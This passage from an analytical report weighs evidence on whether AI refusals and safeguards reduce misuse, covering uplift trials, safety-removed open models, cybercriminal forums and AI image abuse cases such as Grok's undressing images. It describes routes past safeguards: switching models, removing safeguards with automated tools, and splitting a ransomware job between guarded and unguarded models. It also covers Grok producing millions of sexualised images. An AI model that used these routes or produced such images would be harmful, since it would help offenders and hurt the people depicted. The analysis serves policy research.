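The models had their usual safeguards, but 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. This figure comes from written comments, so it includes people who never met a refusal as well as people who easily got round one. Participants could also switch between several models, so a refusal from one was only a small obstacle. Zhang and colleagues suggest that refusals may even push determined users to look elsewhere, because a refusal is easy to recognise. There was no comparison group that used the same models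 without refusals, so nobody can tell how much the refusals lowered the scores.

Amazon ran the largest trial of attack planning (Gupta et al.), with 527 participants and an unreleased model. One group planned with the internet alone, another had the model from the start, and a third planned with the internet on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. Uplift counted as material if the model improved both new and existing plans significantly and by at least a tenth of the grading scale. It met this standard for radiological plans but not for chemical, biological or nuclear ones.

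Amazon then trained the model against the kinds of misuse it had found and updated its content filter. In a second round of testing, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This suggests that safeguards can reduce what people achieve with a model. But Amazon changed the training and the filter together, and only the training would carry over to an open-weight release.

### The four groups a trial of refusals would need

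A two-group trial can measure what a model adds to the internet, but measuring marginal protection takes four groups, usually called arms. One uses the guarded model, one uses the same model without refusals, one uses the best existing substitute, and one has only the internet. Suppose that 6%, 10%, 9% and 5% of these groups succeed, in that order. The comparisons then answer different questions:

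| Comparison | Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Unguarded model and internet only | 5 points | What the model could add to non-AI tools |
| Guarded model and internet only | 1 point | What the official release adds to non-AI tools |
| Unguarded and guarded model | 4 points | What refusals withhold from people who don't switch |
| Unguarded model and best substitute | 1 point | What people lose if they switch |

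The last two rows correspond to the safety gap and the switching loss in tests on models. Here refusals prevent 40% of successes if nobody switches to the substitute, but only 10% if everyone does.

Researchers also have to decide what participants in the guarded arm may do after a refusal. If participants may use only the guarded model and the internet, the trial measures how much help the refusals withhold. If they may use any tool they can find, it measures how much protection remains after people switch, at least for people like the volunteers. Only the second version could show what share of people switch and what share give up, and both figures are inputs to the harm formula.

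No published trial has all four arms:

| Trial | Unguarded model | Guarded model | Best substitute as its own arm | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, 2025 | Classifiers off | No | No | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | Yes, several models | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, 2025 planning trial | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Gupta and colleagues | Before added safeguards | In a later retest | No | Yes |
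| Anthropic, 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | Probably |

The 2024 Anthropic trial comes closest to measuring the effect of refusal training. Gupta and colleagues list it as having 30 experts and three arms. Two arms used versions of Claude 3, one trained to be harmless and one trained only to be helpful, and the third presumably used the internet alone. The trial found no significant uplift, but if the arms were equal in size, each had only ten people. If nobody succeeded in one arm, at least five people in another would have to succeed for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The trial also did not test a rival model, and Claude 3 is a closed model.

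In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) uses automated tests to separate the requests a hosted model's provider refuses from those that a later filter blocks. On one set of legitimate biology questions, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% and Gemini 3.5 refused none, so the choice of substitute could greatly change a trial's result. But Mahato tested no people and does not claim that the safeguards reduce biological risk.

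### How many people a trial needs

Suppose researchers want to tell a 5% success rate from a 10% one. They accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of people needed in each arm is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people the trial needs.

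| Success rates to tell apart | People per arm |
|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 9% and 10% | 13,500 |
| 0.5% and 1% | 4,700 |
| 0.05% and 0.1% | 47,000 |

Four arms of 430 people would total 1,720 participants, more than 11 times as many as Active Site had. The 9% and 10% in the second row are the rates for the substitute and the unguarded model in the four-arm example. A trial large enough to show that refusals withhold help could therefore be far too small to show whether any protection remains after people switch to a substitute.

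The usual 5% significance level may also be too lenient. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends 0.5% for new claims about cause and effect, which raises the first figure in the table from 430 to about 730. The guidelines also warn that people in control groups may secretly use AI. In Active Site's trial, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to using it occasionally.

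Active Site chose its sample size by assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Only 6.6% of the control group did, so the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, and its result can't show that the models gave no help.

The cost of these trials is high but not prohibitive. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, puts the cost of Active Site's trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 1,720 participants would cost $21 million, though it would probably cost less because most of the costs are fixed. Time is a harder constraint. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four leading models came out during Active Site's trial. METR suggests running large trials about twice a year, since a developer can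 tighten a closed model's safeguards afterwards. For an open-weight model, a trial meant to inform the release has to finish before the release.

Researchers can get more information from each participant by recording partial progress. In Active Site's trial, people with AI were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, although they did no better at completing the core tasks. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift trials should describe how people use AI and where they go wrong, without relying on statistical significance. Such descriptions help explain how models assist people, but a developer still needs some estimate of success rates to calculate the harm prevented.

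Even a precise success rate would not measure the probability of an attack. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey in which forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a hypothetical future trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Ethical limits

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use safe substitutes or ask only for a written plan. Romero-Severson and colleagues add that a laboratory task must stay safe even when a novice gets it wrong. Ethics boards reviewed the Los Alamos and Active Site trials, and Active Site's advisers also assessed the risks of publishing the results.

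Safe tasks may not trigger refusals, so people with the guarded model could do as well as people with the unguarded one, even if refusals would hinder work on real weapons. Asking for written attack plans does trigger refusals, but Anthropic gives unguarded models only to trusted people for such work. Researchers could train a model to refuse a harmless subject, such as baking bread, and measure how well people bake with and without the refusals. This trial would be safe to run with thousands of people, though bakers might search for another model less persistently than criminals would.

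Volunteers also have different reasons to continue than misusers do. Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and 128 of the 153 attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. A misuser is not paid to continue after a refusal, but may have a much stronger motive.

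## What offenders are observed to use

Studies of actual offenders avoid the problem of volunteers' motives, but offenders hide what they do. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as models published with their safeguards removed, criminals' forum posts, and accounts that AI companies detect and close.

### The supply of safety-removed models

The most recent survey of the supply, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by the AI security company 10a Labs, covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The company searched Hugging Face and found 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed and 8,164 compressed copies, which need less memory and can run on ordinary computers.

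Different people tend to make the originals and the copies. At least 1,055 accounts published originals, and 61% of them published only one. By contrast, three accounts published 52% of the copies. One of the three takes requests from the public. Another, which had published 936 copies, has disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data. However, 10a Labs reports that further copies of that account's models still circulate. Deleting an original therefore does little to reduce the supply. Action against the few large copiers would affect more models, at least until somebody else took over their work.

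10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used or recommended a safety-removed model. General chatbots made up 37% of them, and cybersecurity tools and programs for processing documents made up 16% each. It classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers had designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It called the rest ambiguous because they could serve both harmful and legitimate purposes.

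The 25% figure is uncertain. An AI model did the sorting in a single pass, and 10a Labs did not measure its error rate. For *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), two security professionals reviewed a smaller set of GitHub applications by hand and judged 14 of 229, or 6%, to be malicious. All 14 were for explicit or offensive role-play and storytelling. The two teams used different definitions and searched at different times, so the true share could be near either figure.

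Outside GitHub, Lin and colleagues confirmed that 52 web services ran on open models without effective safeguards. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. They also found 32 listings on three criminal forums that mentioned such models. Twenty advertised applications, and in the rest experienced users explained how to build a private alternative to the criminal chatbots on sale. These explanations make it easier for low-skill offenders to get round refusals.

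### Why the number of applications grew

Growth in applications followed how easy models were to run more closely than how many models there were. According to 10a Labs, people created about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, when a registry that lets users install a model with a single command was maturing. Production of original safety-removed models increased sharply only in November 2025, after the release of a program that automates the removal of safeguards, rising from about 89 a month to about 338.

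The applications' documentation supports this explanation. It mentions the registry in 43% of cases and downloading a model directly from Hugging Face in 14%. Thirty percent of the applications use one family of safety-removed models, mainly because the registry offers it by default.

This fits the distinction between work that one person does once and work that every user must do. By 2025, volunteers had already removed the safeguards from many models, but the difficulty of getting a copy to run still held back many developers. If misusers behave like these developers, making safeguards harder to remove would protect less than making unsafeguarded copies harder to find and use.

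The timing is only suggestive, however, because AI coding assistants also improved during 2025, so people may have been writing more applications of every kind. A comparison with applications built on official models would help test this, but 10a Labs did not make one.

### What counts and downloads leave out

Other surveys of Hugging Face give different totals. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Sokhansanj searched for labels such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "roleplay" and found 8,608 modified models. Lin and colleagues identified 11,598 models without effective safeguards by tracing which models and training datasets each one was derived from.

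| Survey | Data up to | Models found | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | Compressed copies (about three-quarters of the total) and some models that never had safety training |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Models whose names or descriptions suggest altered safeguards, including role-play models |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies | Models that someone deliberately altered, and compressed versions of them |

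These totals can't show a trend because each team counted something different. NPR made a more consistent comparison, reporting that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular method in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

Many of the models still refuse some requests. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. (10a Labs quotes 74.1% for the modified models, from an earlier version of the paper.) Lin and colleagues gave 55 harmful requests to 84 of the models they had identified, which complied with 69%. A misuser who picks a poor copy may therefore still be refused, but can download a different one with almost no effort or expense. A model can also agree to help and then give useless advice, so compliance is a poor measure of quality.

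Download figures seem closer to actual use, but Hugging Face does not publish the number of people behind them. Sokhansanj explains that someone who runs a model on rented computers may download it again each time a new machine starts, so downloads can overstate the number of users. They can also understate it, because a web service can download a model once and offer it to thousands of customers.

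Download totals also depend on which models count as unguarded. In Lin and colleagues' figures, seven of the ten most downloaded models are original releases by Mistral AI and the research group EleutherAI, and they account for about 40% of all downloads. The most popular is a Mistral base model with almost 20 million. Nobody removed refusals from it, and many people download base models for research or to build their own products. Sokhansanj's narrower set had 43.1 million downloads, only slightly more than the 38.4 million of a single ordinary Qwen model.

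Even perfect figures on use would not measure the harm a model adds. Suppose that a new safety-removed model attracts 10,000 downloads. Automated systems make 9,000 of them, and 990 come from people who write fiction, study AI safety or are just curious. The last ten come from fraudsters who each commit one fraud with the model, and eight of them would have committed the same fraud with an older one. The new model has added two frauds, and would still have added two if more fiction writers had raised the total to 100,000 downloads.

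The surveys show that unaligned copies are plentiful and cheap, which makes a refusal easier to get round, but they don't measure r, the share of blocked misusers who then get one.

### What people ask an open model to do

A study of image editing came closer to measuring misuse by recording requests instead of models. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) describes how AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates technology platforms, put its own image-editing demonstrations on Hugging Face and logged what visitors asked for. The researchers collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages in a week.

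Of these requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual ones were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture. Such requests made up about 60% of the total, although the demonstrations did not advertise sexual content. Nearly 7% of the sexual requests targeted a child. An AI model classified the requests, and the researchers checked a subset by hand. They could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people.

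Visitors got an error message instead of an image, so everyone who made a harmful request got something similar to a refusal. The same set-up could in principle show what people do next, but to protect privacy, the researchers recorded nothing that could identify a visitor. They therefore could not tell who gave up, tried again or went elsewhere.

Those who went elsewhere would have found alternatives easily. AI Forensics tested nine of the models behind leading image-editing demonstrations on Hugging Face with a plain request to undress an AI-generated person, and seven complied. When most alternatives comply, one developer's refusals can prevent harm mainly among people who give up after one refusal.

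### What cybercriminals write about AI

Forum posts can show how offenders react when a tool disappoints them. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) selected 97,895 threads that touched on AI from a collection of more than 100 million posts on cybercrime forums and chat channels. The threads were started between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 2025.

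Two researchers read and labelled 3,203 of the threads. They drew 300 at random and 300 from across the range of topics, while an AI model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to concern AI-assisted coding. The AI-selected threads were longer and more relevant, but Hughes and colleagues say that these threads would have been wholly misleading by themselves. These threads made a fairly small body of discussion about coding look typical and left out more common uses of AI.

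Criminal chatbots, which sellers advertise as models with no guardrails, attracted much interest but little praise. Most posts were requests for free access or speculation about the future of hacking. People who had tried the chatbots often reported that the tools could not produce working code without expert guidance. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had successfully used them to learn or to build tools. When one well-known chatbot closed, users who said they were its developers admitted that it was only an unrestricted chatbot built on an old open model, and that anyone could get the same results without it. Discussion of these chatbots has declined since early 2024.

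Beginners needed AI less than outsiders often assume, because cybercriminals already share and sell ready-made scripts, website templates and attack tools that a beginner can use without understanding them. Many beginners also join forums for company and status, which a chatbot can't provide. AI coding tools mostly helped people who could already program, and those people used the tools largely for generic work such as fixing errors.

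In the formula for harm prevented, this brings q close to p for much ordinary cybercrime. If a beginner succeeds about as often with a ready-made script as with an unguarded model, refusals can prevent harm only when the beginner gives up altogether.

AI made more difference to fraud and spam. Forum members used it to fill websites with text to earn advertising money, run social media accounts, write e-books to sell and keep up conversations in romance scams. Much of this work consists of requests that look harmless on their own, such as expanding a paragraph or writing a friendly message, so refusal training would seldom block it.

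Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026. They searched a total of 175,290 threads and read another 575. From January 2026, many forum members began using Anthropic's Claude for coding, again mostly for generic tasks. Beginners still complained that they needed expertise to get anything useful from AI. Many people announced a finished AI-assisted project and then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

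The extension ended before the release of GLM-5.3, which can build working attacks on Firefox. The conclusion that AI does little for unskilled hackers may therefore be out of date, even if it was right in July.

### Guardrails and friction

Forum members became less successful at getting past guardrails over time. At first they shared prompts that made the main commercial chatbots answer forbidden questions. Hughes and colleagues found that frustration was widespread from late 2024. Working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week, although users described DeepSeek as more lightly guarded than American models. By 2026, the methods had become more elaborate.

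Many discussions then turned to open models that run offline. These models never changed, so a known way past their refusals kept working. But they were generally much less capable than commercial chatbots, ran more slowly and needed expensive hardware. Hughes and colleagues conclude that guardrails add real friction for beginners and make it harder to use AI for crime on a large scale, even when individuals can get past them fairly easily.

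This is one of the few direct observations of displacement from guarded AI models. People who met an obstacle moved to a worse tool, as the formula assumes some will. But the study gives no figures for how many moved, how many gave up or how much less harm they did afterwards. *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, the University of Edinburgh's press release about the study, goes further and credits guardrails on the major chatbots with significant effects in reducing harm. The forum posts are better evidence that guardrails get in offenders' way than that they reduce harm, because the researchers did not count victims or losses.

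Closed models also cause most of the difficulty for misusers. Their developers can block a new workaround within days, which forces misusers to keep looking for another. An open-weight model's refusals don't force this repeated search. Forum members who disliked offline models complained about quality, speed and hardware, which would all be problems even if those models had never had refusal training.

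The study is therefore fairly good evidence that the guardrails of closed models inconvenience offenders, but weak evidence that refusal training in open models does. Refusals in an open model could still matter to a beginner who downloads the official release and never learns how to get round them, but such a person may not post on a forum. Forum posts would then leave out some of the people whom refusals stop most effectively, as well as the successful offenders who have good reason to keep quiet.

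### Prices as a measure of guardrails

Researchers can observe the prices of illegal services more easily than the behavior of individual offenders. In 2023, one forum user offered to turn photographs of women into fake nudes for $1 each, or $75 for 90. Hughes and colleagues see such paid services as a sign that guardrails had some effect, because fewer people would pay if ordinary tools produced the same images freely, as Grok later did. They suggest tracking these prices over time to measure how well some guardrails work.

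Someone whose request a model refuses can use a paid service instead, so the price of that service is a rough upper limit on what the refusal costs them, apart from the trouble of finding a seller and the risk of fraud or blackmail.

Prices also reflect displacement. Suppose sellers use image model A, and its developer adds refusals that nobody can remove. If the sellers switch to model B and still charge $1, the refusals have protected almost nobody from these services. If B is slower and the price rises to $3, some buyers will drop out. A test of A alone would show the same refusal rate in both cases.

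But guardrails are only one influence on the price, which also has to cover the seller's computing, labour and risk of arrest, and may include a large profit. Comparing it with the price of a legal service would remove some of the other influences. If a fake nude costs $1.00 and an ordinary edited portrait costs $0.30, the difference is $0.70. If cheaper computing then cuts both prices by $0.20, the difference stays the same, but someone tracking only the price of the fake nude might wrongly conclude that guardrails had weakened.

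Researchers would also need to know how many images people buy, because stronger guardrails should raise the price and reduce sales, whereas growing demand would raise both. They can easily collect advertised prices but not sales figures, and some advertisements are scams. Hughes and colleagues noticed a marked increase in fake offers of access to Claude in 2026. Prices also don't reflect images that people make at home without paying anyone.

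### Offenders who use guarded models

AI companies have different evidence because they can examine what their own users do. In November 2025, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers were no longer using AI only to save time, but were also deploying malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while running. In May 2026, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift from early experiments to use on an industrial scale. Google drew on investigations of attacks, activity on its Gemini models and its own research.

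Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* describes state-backed groups using AI models. An Iranian group used them to find official email addresses and research potential business partners, so that it could approach targets with a believable story. A North Korean group used Gemini to profile valuable targets from public information. Other groups used AI for programming and to research publicly known security flaws.

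Anthropic has reported similar activity on Claude. According to Hughes and colleagues, the company found cyber-espionage groups using coding assistants to run standard open-source tools on a larger scale, without inventing new techniques. Hughes and colleagues also cite a rebuttal that suggests many of these attempts failed.

Google's account of industrial-scale use differs from the disappointment on the forums partly because the two sources cover different people. Google's reports include governments and professional criminals, while open forums attract many beginners and small-time fraudsters. Incentives may also explain some of the difference. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have reason to present small experiments as a major threat. AI companies may want to show that they catch offenders.

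Some criminal services also depend on models with safeguards. In February 2026, Google described underground services whose sellers claimed to have independent AI models but were using commercial ones with the safeguards bypassed. The sellers could have used a free model with its safeguards removed instead. Forum members also actively trade accounts for the main commercial chatbots and ask for help evading bans.

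### What offenders' choices reveal

If offenders use guarded closed models when unguarded open ones are free, they presumably find the open ones worse or more trouble to use. Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference. The switching loss for a blocked user would then be substantial, and q would be clearly lower than p. The inference is plausible, but it depends on which offenders are observed and what they use the models for.

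AI companies can detect misuse only among their own users. Suppose that 20 of 100 offenders use Gemini and the other 80 run open models at home. If Google catches ten of the 20, its report will describe ten Gemini users, just as it would if all 100 used Gemini and Google caught ten. Investigations of attacks can reveal other tools, but an AI model running on the attacker's own computer may leave no trace on the victim's. A rise in reported cases could also mean that Google has become better at detecting them.

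Evidence about open-weight models that people run at home is mostly anecdotal. NPR describes a member of a chat room for Islamic State supporters who claimed to have used a model with its safeguards removed to research explosives for an attack on a building. Such a claim doesn't show whether the model gave useful answers or how many others asked the same thing in private.

Forums have the opposite bias, since they show only what people choose to post. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that they can't see closed groups or private messages, and that some communities may have moved to other platforms. They argue that real breakthroughs would still have led people to sell tools or guides on the forums, as happened with earlier techniques. That argument is reasonable for tools that skilled criminals want to sell to beginners, but less convincing for a state agency or an extortion gang, which would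 gain more by keeping a good method secret.

Offenders may also choose a guarded model for reasons that have little to do with guardrails. Most of the requests in the Google examples, such as finding an email address or summarising public information, look like ordinary office work. An offender who doesn't expect a refusal will pick the best or most convenient model, so using Gemini for such work is no evidence of what they would do if refused.

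Offenders can also divide the work between models. If nine of the ten tasks in a fraud look harmless, the offender can give those nine to a strong guarded model and the tenth to a weaker unguarded one. Sokhansanj cites researchers who showed that this works for ransomware. They had an unguarded model write a basic version and a more capable guarded model improve it. Refusals prevent almost nothing when the weaker model can do the tenth task, such as writing a threatening message. But if that task is a new attack on well-protected software, the weaker model may fail, causing the whole plan to fail.

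The underground services that secretly run on commercial models are better evidence of a preference for quality, because their customers pay specifically for help that guarded models refuse. But sellers may bypass safeguards to save money rather than to get better answers. A seller with stolen accounts pays nothing for computing, whereas running an open model for hundreds of customers requires hardware.

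Lin and colleagues provide some further evidence from legal and semi-legal services. Of the 52 web services that offered unguarded open models, 71% also offered guarded or closed ones. One sexual role-play service charged between $19.99 and $99.99 a month, and its more expensive subscriptions included access to GPT-4, a closed model. Some customers were evidently willing to pay more for these subscriptions, but the subscriptions also included features such as live voice calls, so we can't tell from the price difference how much customers valued the better model.

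Even a clear preference for closed models would be only indirect evidence about refusal training in open ones. It would suggest that few offenders encounter refusals from open models, which would make N small. A preference based on quality could also fade within months as open models catch up with today's closed ones.

Protections outside the model also make the comparison harder. Google supplements Gemini's internal safeguards with separate classifiers and closes malicious users' accounts. An offender who leaves Gemini for an open model may be avoiding any of these protections, not just the model's refusals.

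Investigators could learn more by starting from crimes instead of tools. When police examine a fraudster's computer, they can sometimes see which models the person tried, in what order, and what happened after a refusal. A random sample of such cases would give the share that involved a safety-removed model, which is one of the two numbers needed for Miettinen's formula. The sample would still leave out people who gave up after a refusal, because they committed no crime.

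## Natural experiments in AI image abuse

If some people give up when a safeguard changes, total abuse would fall, so a count of all abuse before and after the change would also reflect them. Researchers call such a change a natural experiment when nobody arranged it for study, and AI image generation has produced at least three. A developer filtered sexual images out of the training data for one version of an open model, a social network offered an easy way to undress people in photographs and then restricted it, and a leading site for sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of real people) closed. Each time, people could still use other tools or sites.

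### Stable Diffusion with and without sexual training images

Stability AI released the first versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, between August and October 2022. It had trained them on loosely filtered images from the web, including pornography and child sexual abuse material. The company supplied a filter that blocked sexual output, but anyone who downloaded the model could switch it off. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, Stability AI removed adult images from the training data. Users complained, and the company seems to have resumed training on sexual images for SDXL, its July 2023 model, although it published no details.

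In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared the sexual content people had made with each generation. They searched Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models and pictures, for three sexual terms, and also counted the modified models with a sexual tag.

| Version | Sexual images in training data | Search hits for sexual content | Models tagged as sexual | Sexual models per non-sexual model |
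|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | Yes | 179,345 or more | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| 2.x | Filtered | 128 | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | Probably | 300,000 or more | 19,015 | 0.69 |

Civitai displays at most 100,000 results per search, so the true gap in search hits is probably even larger.

People made little sexual content with 2.x, but this doesn't show how much the filtering prevented, because they could keep using 1.x. Suppose people make 1,000 sexual images a month with 1.x. If a filtered version comes out and they all ignore it, the count for the new version is zero, but the total is still 1,000. To measure the harm prevented, researchers would need the total across all versions and an estimate of what it would have been if 2.0 had been unfiltered. Kamachee and colleagues don't give such totals. One user they quote wrote that people had abandoned 2.0 because it couldn't produce sexual content, which suggests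 that many stayed with the old version.

People also avoided 2.x for other purposes. The ratios in the table imply about 75,700 non-sexual models based on 1.x and only about 930 based on 2.x. At the 1.x ratio, people would have made about 456 sexual models alongside those 930, but they made 186. The number of sexual models was therefore 99.5% lower for 2.x than for 1.x, but only about 59% lower after adjusting for the drop in other use.

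Even the 59% is hard to interpret. If people who wanted sexual content left and others followed them, the filtering may have caused much of the general unpopularity too. But 2.0 was also worse at drawing celebrities and imitating artists, which gave people other reasons to avoid it. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the model's architecture or community preferences may explain part of the difference.

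The filtering may still have prevented some harm, because an unfiltered 2.0 might have produced more convincing fakes than 1.x during the eight months before SDXL. The harm prevented would be the difference between what people did with 1.x and what they would have done with an unfiltered 2.0. The heavy sexual use of SDXL suggests that many people wanted a better tool than 1.x.

A later release points the same way. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models on Civitai with the tag "celebrity", nearly all adapted to produce realistic pictures of a particular person. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times by the end of 2024. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a better open image model, and reached almost 2,400 in December. If the older models had been perfect substitutes, Flux should not have increased the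 total. However, adapting a model was also becoming cheaper, so Flux may explain only part of the rise.

Unlike filtering training data, refusal training usually leaves the ability in the model. The output filter on Stable Diffusion 1.x was closer to refusal training because it blocked images the model could already make, and 1.x still became the main tool for making fake sexual images. This case therefore offers mild support for data filtering but is discouraging about safeguards that users can remove.

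Filtering training data doesn't always work either. Alibaba reported filtering inappropriate content from the data for Wan, its open-weight video generator. Yet Wan accounted for 62% of the search hits for sexual video models that Kamachee and colleagues recorded on Civitai and a site that archives its models. Alibaba gave few details about its filter, which may have been weak.

### Copies that survive a ban

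In spring 2025 Civitai tightened its rules and banned models designed to imitate real people, after pressure from payment companies and new regulation. According to Kamachee and colleagues, members of the deepfake community saved more than 5,000 of these models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Some stayed there for nearly five months despite requests to remove them.

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) observed in *Monet* that models moved en masse from Civitai to an archive site on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai changed its policy. They searched eight model-sharing sites and found 23,947 image models advertised for uses that such sites prohibit or restrict, about three-quarters of them for sexual content. About 12% of the total had been banned from their original site but were still available through the archive.

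The 5,000 models moved to Hugging Face equal about 15% of the celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai a few months earlier. The rest may survive on the archive site or on private computers, where newcomers would probably have more trouble finding them. In 2026, Wang and colleagues found only 935 models of real people across all eight sites, 97% fewer than Hawkins and colleagues had counted. But they searched by advertised purpose and could have missed models whose developers disguise their keywords, so the difference is not evidence of a fall of that size.

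A ban may also discourage some people from making new models. Of the 2,804 accounts that had uploaded celebrity models to Civitai, about half had uploaded only one, and their owners may not bother to learn how another site works. One account had uploaded 975, and its owner has much more reason to move.

### Grok's undressing images

Undressing tools were easy to find long before Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began producing sexualized images in large numbers. Jarvis's *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns* cites a 2024 count of at least 50 Telegram bots that claimed to make explicit images and whose displayed monthly user counts totaled more than 4 million. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* describes accounts on the social network X that openly advertised similar tools.

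The Independent reports that on 29 December 2025, X users got a feature that let them alter real photos with Grok. They could reply to a picture with a request, and Grok's account would post the result publicly. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini.

In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many. They used AI models to classify 525,000 of these images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

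The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, made a broader estimate from a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised, which implies about 3 million among all the images. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, which implies more than 23,000 in total.

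The main estimate of 3 million sexualized images has a sampling error of only about 30,000 either way, and the range for images of children is roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The definition of "sexualized" creates more uncertainty. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that CCDH counted realistic pictures of people in underwear or swimwear and did not examine the requests, so the total may include images of invented people and edits that people requested of their own photos. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that adult-content creators seeking attention seemed to account for a sizeable part of the visible images. The number of images made without consent is therefore lower than 3 million, though nobody knows by how much.

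### What happened after X restricted Grok

X restricted Grok's image generation to paying users on 9 January 2026. On 14 January it added a block on edits that undress real people. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that about half of the Grok images it sampled from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal clothing. By 13–14 January the share was below 10%.

The number of such images must have fallen proportionally more than their share, because Conger and colleagues report that the first restriction significantly reduced the total number of images. For example, if the total halved while the share fell from 50% to 10%, the number would fall by 90%.

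X's safeguards probably caused much of this drop, but other explanations are possible. The share had already fallen when X announced the second restriction. AI Forensics infers that X had introduced some safeguards by then. The paywall also changed who could use the feature. Verified accounts made 22% of the images before it and virtually all of them afterwards. French authorities had opened an investigation on 2 January, and other governments were threatening action, which may have frightened some users. Indicator had predicted that the bikini requests would fade as people lost interest.

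The best evidence that the safeguards had an effect is the change in Grok's responses. Conger and colleagues found that after the second restriction, Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, although it still created images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Without daily figures and a comparison group, however, researchers can't separate the safeguards' effect from the effects of the paywall, fear of punishment and fading interest.

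During the surge, Grok typically refused to make nude images but produced images of people in revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. A safety test that asked only for nudity could have measured a high refusal rate while Grok was producing millions of sexualised images.

### Weak safeguards or built-in distribution

Weak safeguards only partly explain the surge. xAI had offered an adult-content mode on Grok's website since August 2025, and X users were already asking Grok to undress people before the new editing feature arrived. The number of images soared once anyone could alter a photo by replying to it and Musk had publicised the idea.

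Public posting probably helped spread the use of Grok for image abuse. AI Forensics found that 95% of the messages addressed to Grok in its sample were replies to other people's posts. In *Grok'd*, the Centre for Information Resilience analysed about 1,600 image requests from one hour on 7 January. More than half used similar or repeated wording, which suggests that many users copied requests they had seen.

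Distribution alone doesn't explain the surge either. Grok could still post on X after the restrictions, but far fewer of its images were sexualised. CIR adds that ChatGPT and Google's image generator, which had basic safeguards, were far less visibly abused. But their images are private unless a user shares them, so abuse would be less visible even without safeguards. Indicator notes that journalists found people using OpenAI's and Google's chatbots for the same purpose.

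| | Images posted publicly by default | Images private by default |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak safeguards** | Grok on X in early January: over 4.4 million images in nine days, at least 41% of them sexualised images of women | Grok's website and app: explicit images, total unknown |
| **Stronger safeguards** | Grok on X by mid-January: fewer images, under 10% showing minimal clothing | ChatGPT and Google's tools: some abuse, total unknown |

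Without totals for private use, nobody can calculate how much of the surge came from weak safeguards and how much from distribution. The two probably reinforced each other, because weak safeguards made the images possible and each public image showed other users what they could ask for. If so, refusals matter most in a product that posts its results where others can see and copy them.

### Where Grok's users went

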